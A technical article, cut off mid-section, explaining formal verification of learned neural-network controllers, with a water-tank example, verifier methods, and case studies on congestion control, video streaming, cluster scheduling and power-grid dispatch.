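# Learned and engineered controllers: when a specification can be written and verified

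## Controllers, specifications and what a proof about a controller says

A controller is the part of a system that repeatedly turns measurements into actions. A thermostat reads the temperature of a room and switches a heater. An autopilot reads the speed and attitude of an aircraft and moves its control surfaces. Engineers call the thing being controlled the plant, which can be a machine, a patient's drug level or a link on the Internet. Each action changes the plant, and the controller then acts on new measurements of it, forming a feedback loop. This loop makes a controller harder to check than a program that computes one answer and stops, because an error in one action affects the next measurement.

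For most of the field's history, controllers were engineered, meaning that people wrote the controller's rule themselves as a formula, a table or a program. In a learned controller, machine learning fits the rule to data or simulated experience. The rule is then usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a process called training sets automatically.

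People switch to learned controllers for several reasons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, observed that trained networks often matched or beat hand-written software. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, add that networks are flexible enough to express control rules for plants with complicated nonlinear behaviour. Sometimes a good engineered rule exists but takes too long to compute or too much memory to store, and a network trained to imitate it gives nearly the same answers with a small, fixed amount of arithmetic. When people have example inputs and outputs but no general algorithm for getting from one to the other, machine learning is the usual choice (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*).

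The reason for using a network affects how it can be checked. If the network imitates a formula that is slow to compute, its outputs can be compared with the formula's. If it was used because nobody could write a rule, there is a fair chance that nobody can specify what a correct answer is either.

An engineer can reason about what a formula does at the extremes, but cannot do this by hand for a learned rule encoded in the weights of a large network. Testing helps, but it samples only finitely many situations from a continuum. Formal verification aims to prove that the system meets a stated requirement in every case that a mathematical model allows, or else to find a concrete case in which it fails.

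### The three inputs

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E), and the property to prove (Φ, or phi). The property, also called the specification, is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. The verifier, a computer program, outputs yes if S satisfies Φ in E and no otherwise.

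A "no" answer usually comes with a counterexample, which is an input or a run of the system that violates Φ. An engineer can replay it to see what went wrong. For a "yes" answer, some tools supply a certificate, a record of the proof that another program can check.

In practice there is a third outcome, "unknown", when the tool runs out of time or its method is too coarse to decide. Seshia and colleagues expect this to be unavoidable in general. For systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, even whether the system can ever reach a given state is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly in every case. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions of soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as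 true. Unsoundness is much worse than incompleteness, because an unsound tool sometimes approves a system that fails, while a sound but incomplete one sometimes returns "unknown".

### A tank that must not run low

A water tank is enough to show all the parts. Call its level h. At each step the controller reads the level from a gauge and sets an inflow

u = max(0, 5 − h),

so the valve opens wider the further the level is below 5, and shuts at 5 or above. An inflow setting of u raises the level by 0.5u. Meanwhile consumers draw off a demand d, which can be anything between 0 and 1 and can change at every step. The next level is

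h' = h + 0.5u − d.

Here S is the rule for u. E consists of the equation for h', the range of d and the assumption that the gauge is accurate. Φ is the statement "if the level starts between 3 and 6, it never falls below 3".

In a simulation with demand drawn at random between 0 and 1, the level stays around 4 and rarely comes near 3, because that takes a long run of nearly maximal demand. A million uneventful steps would therefore be weak evidence about the worst case.

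The proof has two cases. If the level is between 3 and 5, then u = 5 − h, so h' = 0.5h + 2.5 − d. This is smallest when h = 3 and d = 1, giving 3, and largest when h = 5 and d = 0, giving 5. If the level is between 5 and 6, the valve is shut, so h' = h − d, which lies between 4 and 6. In both cases, a tank that starts a step in the range [3, 6] ends it in that range.

An invariant is a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside. Checking one step is enough to cover any number of steps, since each step starts where the last one ended. Finding an invariant is harder. The interval [3.5, 6] is not one, though it looks just as reasonable, because the level can drop from 3.5 to 3.25. For a plant with six or ten interacting quantities, nobody can guess the right set by eye. Li and colleagues describe methods that train a second neural network to mark out the set and then verify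 the controller and the set together.

"Never below 3" is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Specification languages have an operator for each, "always" and "eventually". Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025) illustrate them in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* with an office robot that must never enter the conference room while it is occupied and must at some point visit the break room. A finite recording can show that the robot broke the first rule but not the second, since the robot might still visit the break room after the recording ends.

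Liveness properties are easy to get wrong. For example, a specification might require that the tank, starting empty, eventually reaches level 3. Under constant maximum demand, the level rises to 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and so on, halving the remaining gap at each step but never closing it, so the property is false. "Eventually above 2.9" is true, and "above 2.9 within five steps" is both true and more useful. The deadline makes the requirement a safety property, and engineers often prefer to state it that way.

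### One decision or the whole loop

So far Φ has been about the tank. A requirement can also be about the controller alone, for example "whenever the gauge reads 4 or less, the inflow setting is at least 1". This is a component specification, and it follows directly from the formula. "The level never falls below 3" is a system-level specification, because it is about how the whole arrangement behaves.

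The two kinds of requirement call for different checks. Open-loop verification checks a single decision, testing whether the output is acceptable for all inputs in some range. Cordeiro and colleagues give the usual form, a precondition P on the network's input and a postcondition Q on its output, with the verifier searching for an input that satisfies P while the output violates Q. Closed-loop verification checks how the controller and plant behave together over time. If x is the state of the plant, π the controller and f the plant's equation, it examines the combined map x' = f(x, π(x)) rather than π alone. The proof about [3, 6] was closed-loop. An invariant reduces a question about all future time to a question about one application of the combined map, which a tool built for open-loop verification can often answer.

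Open-loop results are easier to get, and they are easy to over-read. The tank shows how, once its environment changes.

If the maximum demand rises to 1.5, the proof no longer holds, even though the controller is unchanged. From a level of 3, the controller sets u = 2, the tank gains 1 and loses 1.5, and the level drops to 2.5, which is a counterexample to the original guarantee. The same algebra still shows a weaker guarantee, that [2, 6] is an invariant under the higher demand.

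If the maximum demand is 1 again but the gauge can read up to 2 too high, a true level of 3 may show as 5, so the valve stays shut and the level can fall to 2. The gauge may then show 4, so the controller sets u = 1, and the level can fall to 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125. The invariant is now [1, 6], and the provable floor is 1. In general, with maximum demand D and maximum gauge error e, the floor is 5 − 2D − e. Each extra unit of gauge error lowers the floor by 1, while each extra unit of maximum demand lowers it by 2 because the valve makes up only half of any shortfall in a step.

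If e is unbounded, the tank has no guaranteed minimum level. A gauge stuck at 5 keeps the valve shut while three steps of full demand drain the tank from 3 to empty. The component specification still holds throughout, because the gauge never reads 4 or less.

This is a good argument for putting the effort into system-level specifications, and Seshia and colleagues make a version of it for road vehicles. "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is fairly easy to state precisely without referring to machine learning, whereas a specification for the part that recognises pedestrians may be impossible to write. However, proving the system-level property for the tank required a number for e. The manufacturer of a float gauge can supply that number, but there may be no such number for perception, the task of working out the state of the world from raw sensor data such as camera images.

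### How verifiers handle neural networks

The tank's controller is a neural network with a single unit. Most networks that people try to verify consist of units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs, add a constant to get z, and apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), short for rectified linear unit. The rule u = max(0, 5 − h) is one such unit with weight −1 and constant 5. A unit is active when z is positive, in which case it outputs z, and otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. In each case the output is a linear function of h, which is why the proof above split into cases at h = 5 and then needed only school algebra.

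Solvers use case splitting to do this on a larger scale. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers look for values that satisfy a mixture of logical and arithmetic constraints, here "the input is allowed and the output is bad". If no such values exist, the property holds. Mixed-integer solvers work in much the same way, with an extra variable for each unit that equals 0 or 1 depending on the case. A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300-unit networks that Katz and colleagues studied. Their algorithm, Reluplex, delays each split as long as it can, and in their experiments many units never needed one. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the worst case remains exponential.

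Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the difficulty is not limited to one algorithm. Roughly, a proposed counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check, because a network can encode such a problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that shows this directly. The set's designer encoded random logical formulas as networks with a single hidden layer, so that an input violating the specification exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such formula, which no known algorithm is.

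The strongest current tools mostly avoid enumeration by computing with ranges. In the tank example, they would take all levels from 3 to 6 at once. Then 5 − h lies between −1 and 2, so u lies between 0 and 2, and h' lies between 3 + 0 − 1 = 2 and 6 + 1 − 0 = 7. These bounds are correct but too wide to be useful, because the arithmetic pairs the lowest level with the smallest inflow, a combination the controller never produces. Cutting the range into smaller pieces helps, but with this crude method the piece that touches 3 always narrowly fails, however small it is.

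Li and colleagues explain the verifier α,β-CROWN, which is based on linear bound propagation. This method keeps the connection between level and inflow by enclosing each ReLU between two lines. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number r, then any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU, and the line r(z − l)/(r − l) lies above it. In the tank, l = −1 and r = 2. With α = 1, the lower line gives u ≥ 5 − h, so h' ≥ 0.5h + 2.5 − d, which is at least 3. The upper line gives u ≤ 2(6 − h)/3, so h' ≤ 2h/3 + 2, which is at most 6. One pass proves both ends of the invariant without a case split. With α = 0, the lower bound would have been 2 and the proof would have failed, which is why the tool tunes these slopes automatically.

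In a network with many layers, the slack between the lines accumulates, and one pass is often not enough. The verifier then uses branch-and-bound, which splits the input range into pieces, bounds each piece separately, discards those that pass and splits the rest again. On a smaller piece, more units stay in a single case, and the lines fit the other units more tightly. A graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of pieces at a time. Before any of this, the tool usually searches briefly for a counterexample, a step called falsification, because a false property is often quick to refute.

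These methods have improved considerably. At the 2026 competition, three of thirteen tools settled all 186 questions about a family of 45 small collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The original verification runs for those questions took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also settled all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million weights. The runner-up was Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

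Network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, though. Another set of 80 questions concerned the stability of a flying robot under a learned controller, with the controller, plant and stability condition all encoded in one network of 275 weights. Two tools settled all 80, and no other tool settled more than nine. Some tools can therefore settle closed-loop questions of this kind for plants with a few state variables, but this remains specialist work.

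### What a proof leaves open

A verifier's positive result applies only to S, E and Φ as written, and any of the three can be wrong.

If Φ requires only that the level never fall below 3, a controller that ignores the gauge and always sets u = 2 also satisfies it. The tank then gains 1 per step, loses at most 1, and eventually overflows. This controller could still be proved to satisfy Φ, and a training process that rewarded only staying above the lower limit could well produce it. Here the omission is obvious, and adding the upper limit of 6 repairs the specification. In a system with dozens of requirements, a missing one tends to be discovered after an accident.

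From the tank example alone, I would guess that most problems come from the environment model, because consumers could draw 1.5 whatever we prove about the controller.

Widening the model can make a controller fail verification because of conditions that never occur, as the tank controller would if E allowed a demand of 10 per step. Seshia and colleagues see both problems in road traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and where a model that permits every conceivable behaviour produces too many spurious counterexamples. They suggest stating the assumptions explicitly and checking them during operation. For the tank, that would mean a flow meter on the outlet and an alarm when demand exceeds 1. Such a check is called a run-time monitor, and designers often pair it with a fallback, a simpler engineered controller that takes over when the check fails.

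S can also differ from the system that actually runs. Verifiers mostly analyze networks as if they computed with exact real numbers, but computers round. Szász and colleagues proved that a guarantee for the exact network need not hold when the same network runs in rounded arithmetic. The tank's proof is vulnerable to this because its worst case is exactly 3, which leaves no margin, so the slightest downward rounding breaks it. Moving the target level from 5 to 5.1 raises the worst case to 3.1 and leaves room for small errors. Such a margin doesn't help if a programmer has wired the gauge to the wrong input or the valve sticks.

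Verifiers are software and can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or for claiming a counterexample without valid evidence, including the winner, which received one. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want to require tools to produce a proof whenever they report that no counterexample exists, so that a second program can check the result.

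## Internet traffic control: learned policies checked against written requirements

Congestion control is the task of choosing how fast a computer sends data over the Internet, and it is much like the tank controller's task. The data waits in queues at routers along the way, and the sender can judge the state of those queues only from how late its packets (the small units in which data travels) arrive and how many never arrive. It needs to send fast enough to use the available capacity without overflowing the queues, because an overflow causes everyone on the same link to lose packets.

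The engineered rules for internet traffic control are short. TCP CUBIC raises its sending rate along a cubic curve until packets go missing, then cuts it. BBR estimates the capacity of the slowest link on the path and the delay of an empty path, and sends at about the rate that fills the link without building a queue. CUBIC can leave a lot of capacity unused on links whose capacity changes quickly. Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, simulated a link that switched between 20 and 40 megabits per second. CUBIC used 65.5% of the capacity, and a learned controller called Aurora used 93.8%. *Fair-Aurora* is a student course report that uses a simplified simulator, but its figure for Aurora is close to the roughly 92% that Aurora's designers published.

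### Three learned policies

Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM were all trained with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and training adjusts its weights to increase the reward it receives. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy.

Aurora sets a sending rate using three numbers from each of its last ten decisions: how fast delay was rising or falling (the latency gradient), the delay divided by the lowest delay seen so far (the latency ratio), and packets sent divided by packets that arrived (the sending ratio). Both ratios equal 1 at best and grow as the link gets congested. Aurora's neural network turns these 30 numbers into one output. A positive output raises the rate and a negative one lowers it. In the settings that Mbrice and Liu list, an output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5% and an output of −1 lowers it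 by about 2.4%, so wrong decisions do serious harm only when many occur in a row.

Pensieve uses a neural network to choose the quality of streaming video. A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of about four seconds and stores every chunk at several bitrates, which in this case are six bitrates from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. A player runs out of video and freezes if it picks too high a bitrate, and shows a needlessly blurry picture if it picks one too low. Engineered players use rules such as RobustMPC, which plans a few chunks ahead from a cautious forecast of download speed. Pensieve's neural network has 25 inputs, including the seconds of video in the buffer, the speeds and durations of the last eight downloads, and the number of chunks left.

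DeepRM schedules jobs on a computing cluster. Its inputs are the processor and memory capacity in use and the resources needed by the jobs at the head of the queue. It either starts one of those jobs or waits. Typical engineered rules start the shortest job first, or the job that best fits the free capacity.

### Why these policies suit verification

In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) built whiRL, a tool for formally verifying policies like these. They give three reasons why such policies are unusually good candidates for verification. Experts choose a small number of meaningful inputs, so people can state requirements in terms of them. The networks are small. Each input is largely the previous input shifted by one step, which makes sequences of decisions easier to reason about.

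Having fewer inputs makes a specification easier to write, but what the inputs mean seems to matter more. For Aurora, "the link is in excellent condition" becomes a few numerical conditions: every latency gradient is between −0.01 and 0.01, every latency ratio is between 1.00 and 1.01, and every sending ratio is exactly 1. DeepRM's input is an image with at least 2,400 cells, but "the cluster is full" is still easy to write down because each cell, unlike a pixel in a camera image, describes a definite piece of the cluster's capacity or of a waiting job's needs.

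Even well-chosen inputs can complicate verification. Pensieve receives the speed and duration of each past download, which multiply to give the chunk's size. Verifiers for ReLU networks generally cannot express a product of two unknowns, so Eliyahu and colleagues limited themselves to questions that fixed either the speed or the duration. They also concede that thresholds such as 1.01 are fairly arbitrary, and there is no clear reason to call a latency ratio of 1.01 excellent but not 1.02.

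Their survey of thirteen learned systems lists 20 neurons for DeepRM, 48 for Aurora and 384 for Pensieve, and the largest fixed figure is about 1,500. Small size is a weaker reason now, because verifiers can settle some questions about far larger networks, as the 2026 competition showed, and newer network controllers are more complicated. Sage, a congestion controller from 2023, takes 69 inputs. Checking a sequence of decisions also makes the problem larger, even for a small network, since five consecutive decisions require five copies of the network.

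The shifting window makes Aurora much easier to check. After each decision, three new numbers replace the three oldest, so 27 of the next 30 inputs are already known. Five consecutive decisions therefore involve 42 different numbers instead of 150. DeepRM has no such window, but its image changes by simple bookkeeping rules when a job starts or finishes.

However, the window does not determine the three new numbers. In a real network they depend on the rate the sender has just chosen, on the queues and on other traffic. whiRL mostly leaves them free, so after any decision the next measurements can be anything the requirement's conditions allow. The environment model E therefore contains almost none of the plant. Eliyahu and colleagues chose this deliberately. A proof under such a permissive model also covers real networks, though some counterexamples may be ones that could not occur in a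 real network.

### Searching for violations, then ruling them out

whiRL searches for violations with a technique called bounded model checking. It places k copies of the network side by side, one for each decision, and adds constraints that link each copy's input to the one before. Let I(x) mean that x is an allowed starting input, T(x, x') that x' can follow x, and B(x) that x is a bad state, meaning one in which the policy's response breaks the requirement. The tool then asks an ordinary neural network verifier whether any inputs satisfy

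I(x₁) and T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and (B(x₁) or … or B(xₖ)).

A solution is a run that reaches a bad state within k steps. For a liveness property, the tool instead searches for a run that returns to an earlier input without passing through a good state, because such a loop could repeat forever.

If the search finds nothing, the requirement might still fail at step k + 1. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) addresses this problem with k-induction in whiRL 2.0. To prove that the system always eventually reaches a good state, the tool checks whether there is a sequence of k consecutive states, starting from any state, that contains no good one. If there is none, every run reaches a good state at least once every k steps, however long it lasts. If the tool finds such a sequence, the result is inconclusive, because the sequence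 may start from a state the system never reaches or may end one step later. The tool then has to try a larger k.

The version for safety properties shows that k safe steps in a row are never followed by an unsafe one, and checks the first k steps separately. The tank's invariant was an example with k = 1. whiRL 2.0 alternates between the two techniques, increasing k each time, until it finds a violation, completes a proof or runs out of time.

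A liveness proof obtained this way always includes a deadline of k steps. In the worst case, the number of cases to check grows from 2ⁿ to 2ᵏⁿ. For one of the Aurora requirements, Eliyahu and colleagues' searches took seconds up to k = 3, minutes up to k = 6, and hours at k = 7 and 8. From k = 9 on, they reached the 24-hour limit.

### What the tools proved and refuted

The table combines the main results from the two versions of whiRL.

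| Policy | Requirement | Result | Steps and time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | Eventually raise the rate if conditions stay excellent | Proved by Amir and colleagues (but see below) | k = 2, seconds |
| Aurora | Eventually lower the rate if conditions stay poor | Proved | k = 5, about 4.5 hours |
| Aurora | Never lower the rate when conditions are excellent | False | single decision |
| Aurora | Always lower the rate at once when losses are heavy | False | single decision, seconds |
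| Pensieve | Do not stream a whole short video at the lowest quality when downloads are fast | False | k = 2 to 8 |
| Pensieve | Do not choose high quality when the buffer is low and downloads are slow | Proved under stated assumptions | k = 1, about 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | Start a job when the cluster is free and small jobs are waiting | Proved | single decision, seconds |
| DeepRM | Wait when the cluster is full | False | single decision, seconds |

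The Aurora results are consistent because k = 2, meaning that at least one of any two consecutive decisions under excellent conditions raises the rate. The policy can wrongly slow down on an excellent link, but its next decision has to be an increase. Amir and colleagues also bounded the worst wrong decrease. Their tool repeatedly halves an interval of possible outputs, using the verifier each time to check whether the network's output can go that low, and finds a bound within seconds. For a controller that takes small steps, that bound is arguably more informative than the failed requirement.

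The two papers conflict, though. Eliyahu and colleagues reported that the requirement to raise the rate eventually was false, with a counterexample at k = 2 in which the network kept lowering its rate to the minimum and stayed there. Amir and colleagues describe the same requirement as one the earlier tool could not verify, and do not discuss the counterexample. A differently trained network could explain the conflict, since a proof applies to only one set of weights, but neither paper establishes whether it does. It would therefore be unwise to state as a general fact that Aurora eventually speeds up.

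Amir and colleagues found direct evidence that retraining can change when a policy fails in ways that average reward does not reveal. They trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until each earned about the same reward as the original, then searched for the loss levels at which each copy failed to slow down. Some copies failed only when the highest sending ratio in the recent history was at least twice the lowest. In others, failure depended on the absolute level of the ratios.

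whiRL found videos of 12 to 36 seconds for which Pensieve's policy chose the lowest quality for every chunk after the first, although each chunk downloaded faster than it played. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect the reward, which punishes freezing heavily and gives too little credit for using spare capacity. Amir and colleagues describe the positive result as lowering the resolution when conditions are poor, but the formal property is narrower. It requires only that the network not choose the highest of the six resolutions when the last chunk had a fixed low bitrate, the buffer holds four seconds of video and recent downloads took between 4 and 15 seconds. A policy that chose the second-highest resolution in those conditions would also satisfy it.

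DeepRM's failure is more general than the first counterexamples suggested. Amir and colleagues proved that whenever the queue holds identical jobs, the network ranks starting the second job above waiting, whatever the load on the cluster. This explains both DeepRM rows in the table. The policy starts a job on a free cluster for the same reason it tries to start one on a full cluster, so satisfying the free-cluster requirement is no evidence that it has learned to take load into account. Whether the failure does any harm depends on the surrounding software. If the cluster rejects jobs that don't fit, the mistake would just result in a wait.

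Eliyahu and colleagues caution that their negative results come from variants of the three systems, not the originals. Aurora used a smooth activation function that their verifier could not handle, so they replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network to a similar reward. Pensieve and DeepRM originally output probabilities, but the variants always take one definite action. Some of the original systems also have hand-written checks that override the network in unusual situations. More training or different data might remove the violations.

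More training may not be enough. When the same team tested Aurora after each of seven training episodes, the requirements that held at the end already held after the first episode, and the others never held. This fits their suspicion about rewards. Training quickly teaches a policy to avoid whatever the reward punishes severely, but it may never teach the policy to meet the other requirements.

### From single situations to whole ranges

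Each of these requirements describes one narrow situation, and somebody had to think of it. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, object that this leaves most of the possible inputs unchecked. Their tool, diffRL, checks statements that compare two decisions of the same policy:

for every input x in the operating range and every allowed change s, f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d.

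Here π is the policy, f measures how its two decisions differ, and d is the tolerance. Under a robustness requirement, the decision must not change much when any or all inputs change slightly. Under a monotonicity requirement, the decision must not move in the wrong direction when one input rises and the others stay fixed. For example, Pensieve should not choose a much lower bitrate because the measured download speed went up. An engineer can write this requirement without knowing the right bitrate for any situation, which is a considerable advantage because nobody in this field has a list of correct answers.

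To check such a statement, diffRL puts two copies of the network side by side and feeds them inputs that differ by s. Pensieve's decision is the one with the largest of six outputs, and verifiers handle this selection step badly. The tool therefore lists every pair of decisions that would break the requirement and checks each pair separately. If a drop of three or more quality levels counts as a violation, there are six such pairs, and the requirement holds if all six are impossible. Zangooei and colleagues ran each check on different types of verifiers, with a limit of ten minutes.

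For Pensieve, the verifiers settled most questions when each input was confined to the middle 60% or 80% of its range, but the share of unresolved questions rose sharply as this approached 100%. A version with 27,142 parameters left about 45% fewer questions unresolved than one with 103,174, and the two earned nearly the same reward throughout training. This is a strong practical reason to train the smaller network, at least when someone intends to verify it. Using several verifiers also helped. For the larger network, about 60% of the questions that got an answer could be decided by only one of the two applicable tools.

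Violations of the download-speed requirement became rarer as Pensieve's training went on, but a few remained at the end. Some verification queries that returned "safe" at one point in training also returned "unsafe" later, so an operator who retrains a policy has to verify it again.

Zangooei and colleagues' version of Aurora, a different network with three layers of 128 neurons and only three past steps of history, met all three of its requirements at 70% coverage and violated all three at 100%. The 70% applies to each of the nine inputs separately, so the safe region fills about 4% of the full box of inputs (0.7⁹). It also leaves out the edges of the box. A link with no queue and no losses puts both ratios at the end of their range, so the proof at 70% doesn't cover the excellent conditions that Aurora's earlier requirements were about.

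The most striking violation came from CMARS, a policy that divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users with different service agreements. In a lightly loaded network, changing the inputs by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 moved its allocation from 3 units of capacity to 29, out of about 30. Measurement noise could easily be that large. Engineers would be unlikely to find this violation by choosing test cases, because a lightly loaded network doesn't look dangerous.

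diffRL gives up something for its breadth. It checks one decision at a time, so it is open-loop verification of a component specification, whereas whiRL can follow several decisions in a row from a much smaller set of inputs. And as Zangooei and colleagues point out, a network that gives the same output for every input would pass all their checks.

### Training towards a proof, and guarding without one

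When verification fails, the engineer has a counterexample but still has to fix the policy. To avoid this, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, moved the verifier into the training process. Their system, since renamed Canopy, builds on Orca, a congestion controller that is part engineered and part learned. The engineered part, CUBIC, proposes a congestion window, the amount of data that may be in transit at once. The learned part, a neural network, multiplies that window by 2²ᵃ, where a lies between −1 and 1, so the result is always between one quarter and four times what CUBIC proposed.

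Serious mistakes are still possible. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, CUBIC computed a window above 100 on a link with short queues, and Orca's network repeatedly reduced it to below 50. In another, random noise of up to 5% in the measured delay was enough to leave much of the link idle.

Canopy takes a range of inputs, computes guaranteed bounds [p, q] on the network's output, and measures how far they extend outside the permitted range [l, u]. That distance becomes part of the reward, so training pushes the worst case, as well as the average, towards the requirement. A yes-or-no verdict would be a poor training signal, because an untrained network nearly always fails and the verdict wouldn't show which way to improve. Yang and colleagues report 95th-percentile queueing delays up to 78% lower than Orca's, with similar use of the link. The certificates cover large parts of the input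 space but not all of it. For a requirement about delay, for example, the verifier treats delay as a range and the other inputs as fixed values.

In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) doubt that verification can establish how much achievable performance a learned controller might lose, which is what operators care about most. They argue that proving anything about Sage's throughput would require a mathematical model of its neural network, the operating system's timing, the queues and the changing link over hundreds of round trips. Their tool, ReGuard, instead searches for bad cases by running the controller in a simulated or emulated network.

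The search maximises regret, which is how much better the best available policy performs than the learned controller under the same network conditions. A search for low performance alone tends to find outages in which no policy could succeed. Because nobody can compute the ideal policy for a whole network, ReGuard compares Sage with the best of several engineered rules, including CUBIC and BBR. In one scenario, with high capacity and occasional packet loss, Sage achieved 94% less throughput than BBR. In their worst scenarios, Sage, Pensieve and Park (a policy that assigns jobs to servers) lost 43 to 64% of the achievable performance.

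Hè and colleagues describe the result as a certified lower bound, which guarantees that the controller can do at least this badly. The matching upper bound depends on how close the search came to the true worst case. A search by reinforcement learning doesn't measure that, so an operator still doesn't know whether the controller can do worse.

ReGuard then compares what the learned controller and the better rule did in each bad scenario, and derives simple threshold rules from the differences. When one of these rules matches during operation, the controller acts more or less aggressively by a limited amount. Otherwise it acts as before. The rules removed 79 to 85% of the worst gaps after one round. In an earlier version of the paper, Hè and colleagues also report that, on ordinary traffic, the guarded Sage did slightly better than the original and every retrained version did worse.

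The rules are readable, which helps with diagnosis. In the bad scenarios for Park, the policy sent 76% of jobs to one of the slowest servers, although at least one fast server was idle 98% of the time. The rules that correct this use job size and the load on particular servers, so an operator can check them by eye. The rules come with no proof, but Eliyahu and colleagues note that whiRL could in principle include override rules in its model and verify the guarded system as a whole.

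### Fairness, throughput and unfamiliar networks

The proved requirements are only a small part of what anyone wants from a congestion controller. For example, Aurora is proved to eventually lower its rate in poor conditions, but "poor" here means ten intervals in a row with delay within 1% of its minimum and at least half of the packets lost. A controller that held its rate until half of its packets were lost would meet this requirement, even though it would badly harm other traffic on the same link. Nearly all ordinary sharing happens in conditions between these and the excellent ones.

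Fairness between senders falls in that gap. Engineers often measure it with Jain's index,

J = (x₁ + … + x_N)² / (N(x₁² + … + x_N²)),

where xᵢ is the throughput of sender i. The index is 1 when all N senders get equal shares and 1/N when one takes everything. When Mbrice and Liu put Aurora and CUBIC on the same simulated link, Aurora took on average 9.5 times CUBIC's throughput, and J averaged 0.62. Two Auroras shared much better, with J around 0.90. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one simplified simulator and a single training run for each variant, and the authors could not reproduce a much worse result for competing Auroras that they cite from earlier work. Still, Aurora's training involved one sender at a time, so there was little reason for it to learn to share.

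In their attempts at a repair, quadrupling the penalty for lost packets brought the ratio down to 5.2, but a penalty for exceeding a fair share, tuned against another Aurora, raised the ratio against CUBIC to 13. The classic engineered approach, which increases the rate steadily and cuts it by a fixed fraction after a loss, provably converges to equal shares under idealised conditions, and none of the learned policies has such a proof.

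Fairness can be specified precisely, for example as "Within 30 seconds of a new sender joining, J stays above 0.9." But this is a system-level requirement, so checking it means modelling at least two controllers and the queue they share. Total throughput is also a system-level property, because it depends on how the link responds to the chosen rates as well as on the policy. None of the verification work on Aurora attempts to check either.

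Unfamiliar networks are less of a worry. Designers train these policies on simulated or recorded traffic, so good test results may not carry over to links that behave differently. For Eliyahu and colleagues, this is a main reason to verify. A whiRL proof makes no assumption about which conditions are common, so it still holds on a new network if the measurements fall within the stated ranges. This is possible because the proof's environment model includes so little of the network. A proof about throughput or fairness would have to model the queues and the competing traffic, and it would not cover any network that behaves differently from that model.

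## Electricity grids: learned dispatch with limits that can be checked

A grid operator also has to share out limited capacity, but unlike an Internet sender, it has good equations for the system it controls. Production has to match demand almost exactly at every moment, and each generator and line can safely produce or carry only so much power. Optimal power flow is the task of finding the cheapest generator outputs that meet these constraints. Operators use it to clear electricity markets, plan new capacity and study reliability.

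The simplest version is linear. Let d be the demands at the grid's buses (the points where lines, generators and consumers connect), p the generator outputs and c their costs per unit. The problem is to minimise c₁p₁ + … + cₙpₙ subject to

total output = total demand,

p_min ≤ p ≤ p_max for every generator,

|Φ(p − d)| ≤ f_max for every line.

Φ is a table of numbers that depends on the grid's layout and converts the net power entering at each bus into the flow on each line. This "DC" model ignores losses and assumes constant voltages, but it underlies most electricity markets in the United States, according to *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath, Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues, 2024).

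The three constraints are already a specification, and their limits come from the equipment's ratings, whereas Aurora's verifiers had to choose a threshold for "excellent" conditions. The model does not represent time, so an open-loop check of one decision covers everything in it.

A learned dispatcher is a neural network, usually trained on a conventional solver's answers, that takes the demands as input and returns generator outputs. It replaces the solver's search with one pass of arithmetic, which can be hundreds or thousands of times faster but does not guarantee that the outputs respect the limits.

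### The worst case over a range of demands

Suppose that total demand D lies between 80 and 120 MW, and that a learned rule gives each of two generators half of it. The first generator can produce at most 55 MW and the second at most 100. The rule is safe up to D = 110 MW. Above that, it exceeds the first generator's limit by D/2 − 55 MW, and a verifier would return D = 120 as the counterexample, with a violation of 5 MW. In a test with demands spread evenly over the range, three-quarters of the cases would pass, and the average violation over all cases would be about 0.6 MW.

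For a network with hundreds of inputs, nobody can see where the worst case lies. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, found it with a mixed-integer solver. For each ReLU unit with input z between l (negative) and r (positive), they introduced an output y, a variable b that is either 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ rb, y ≤ z − l(1 − b).

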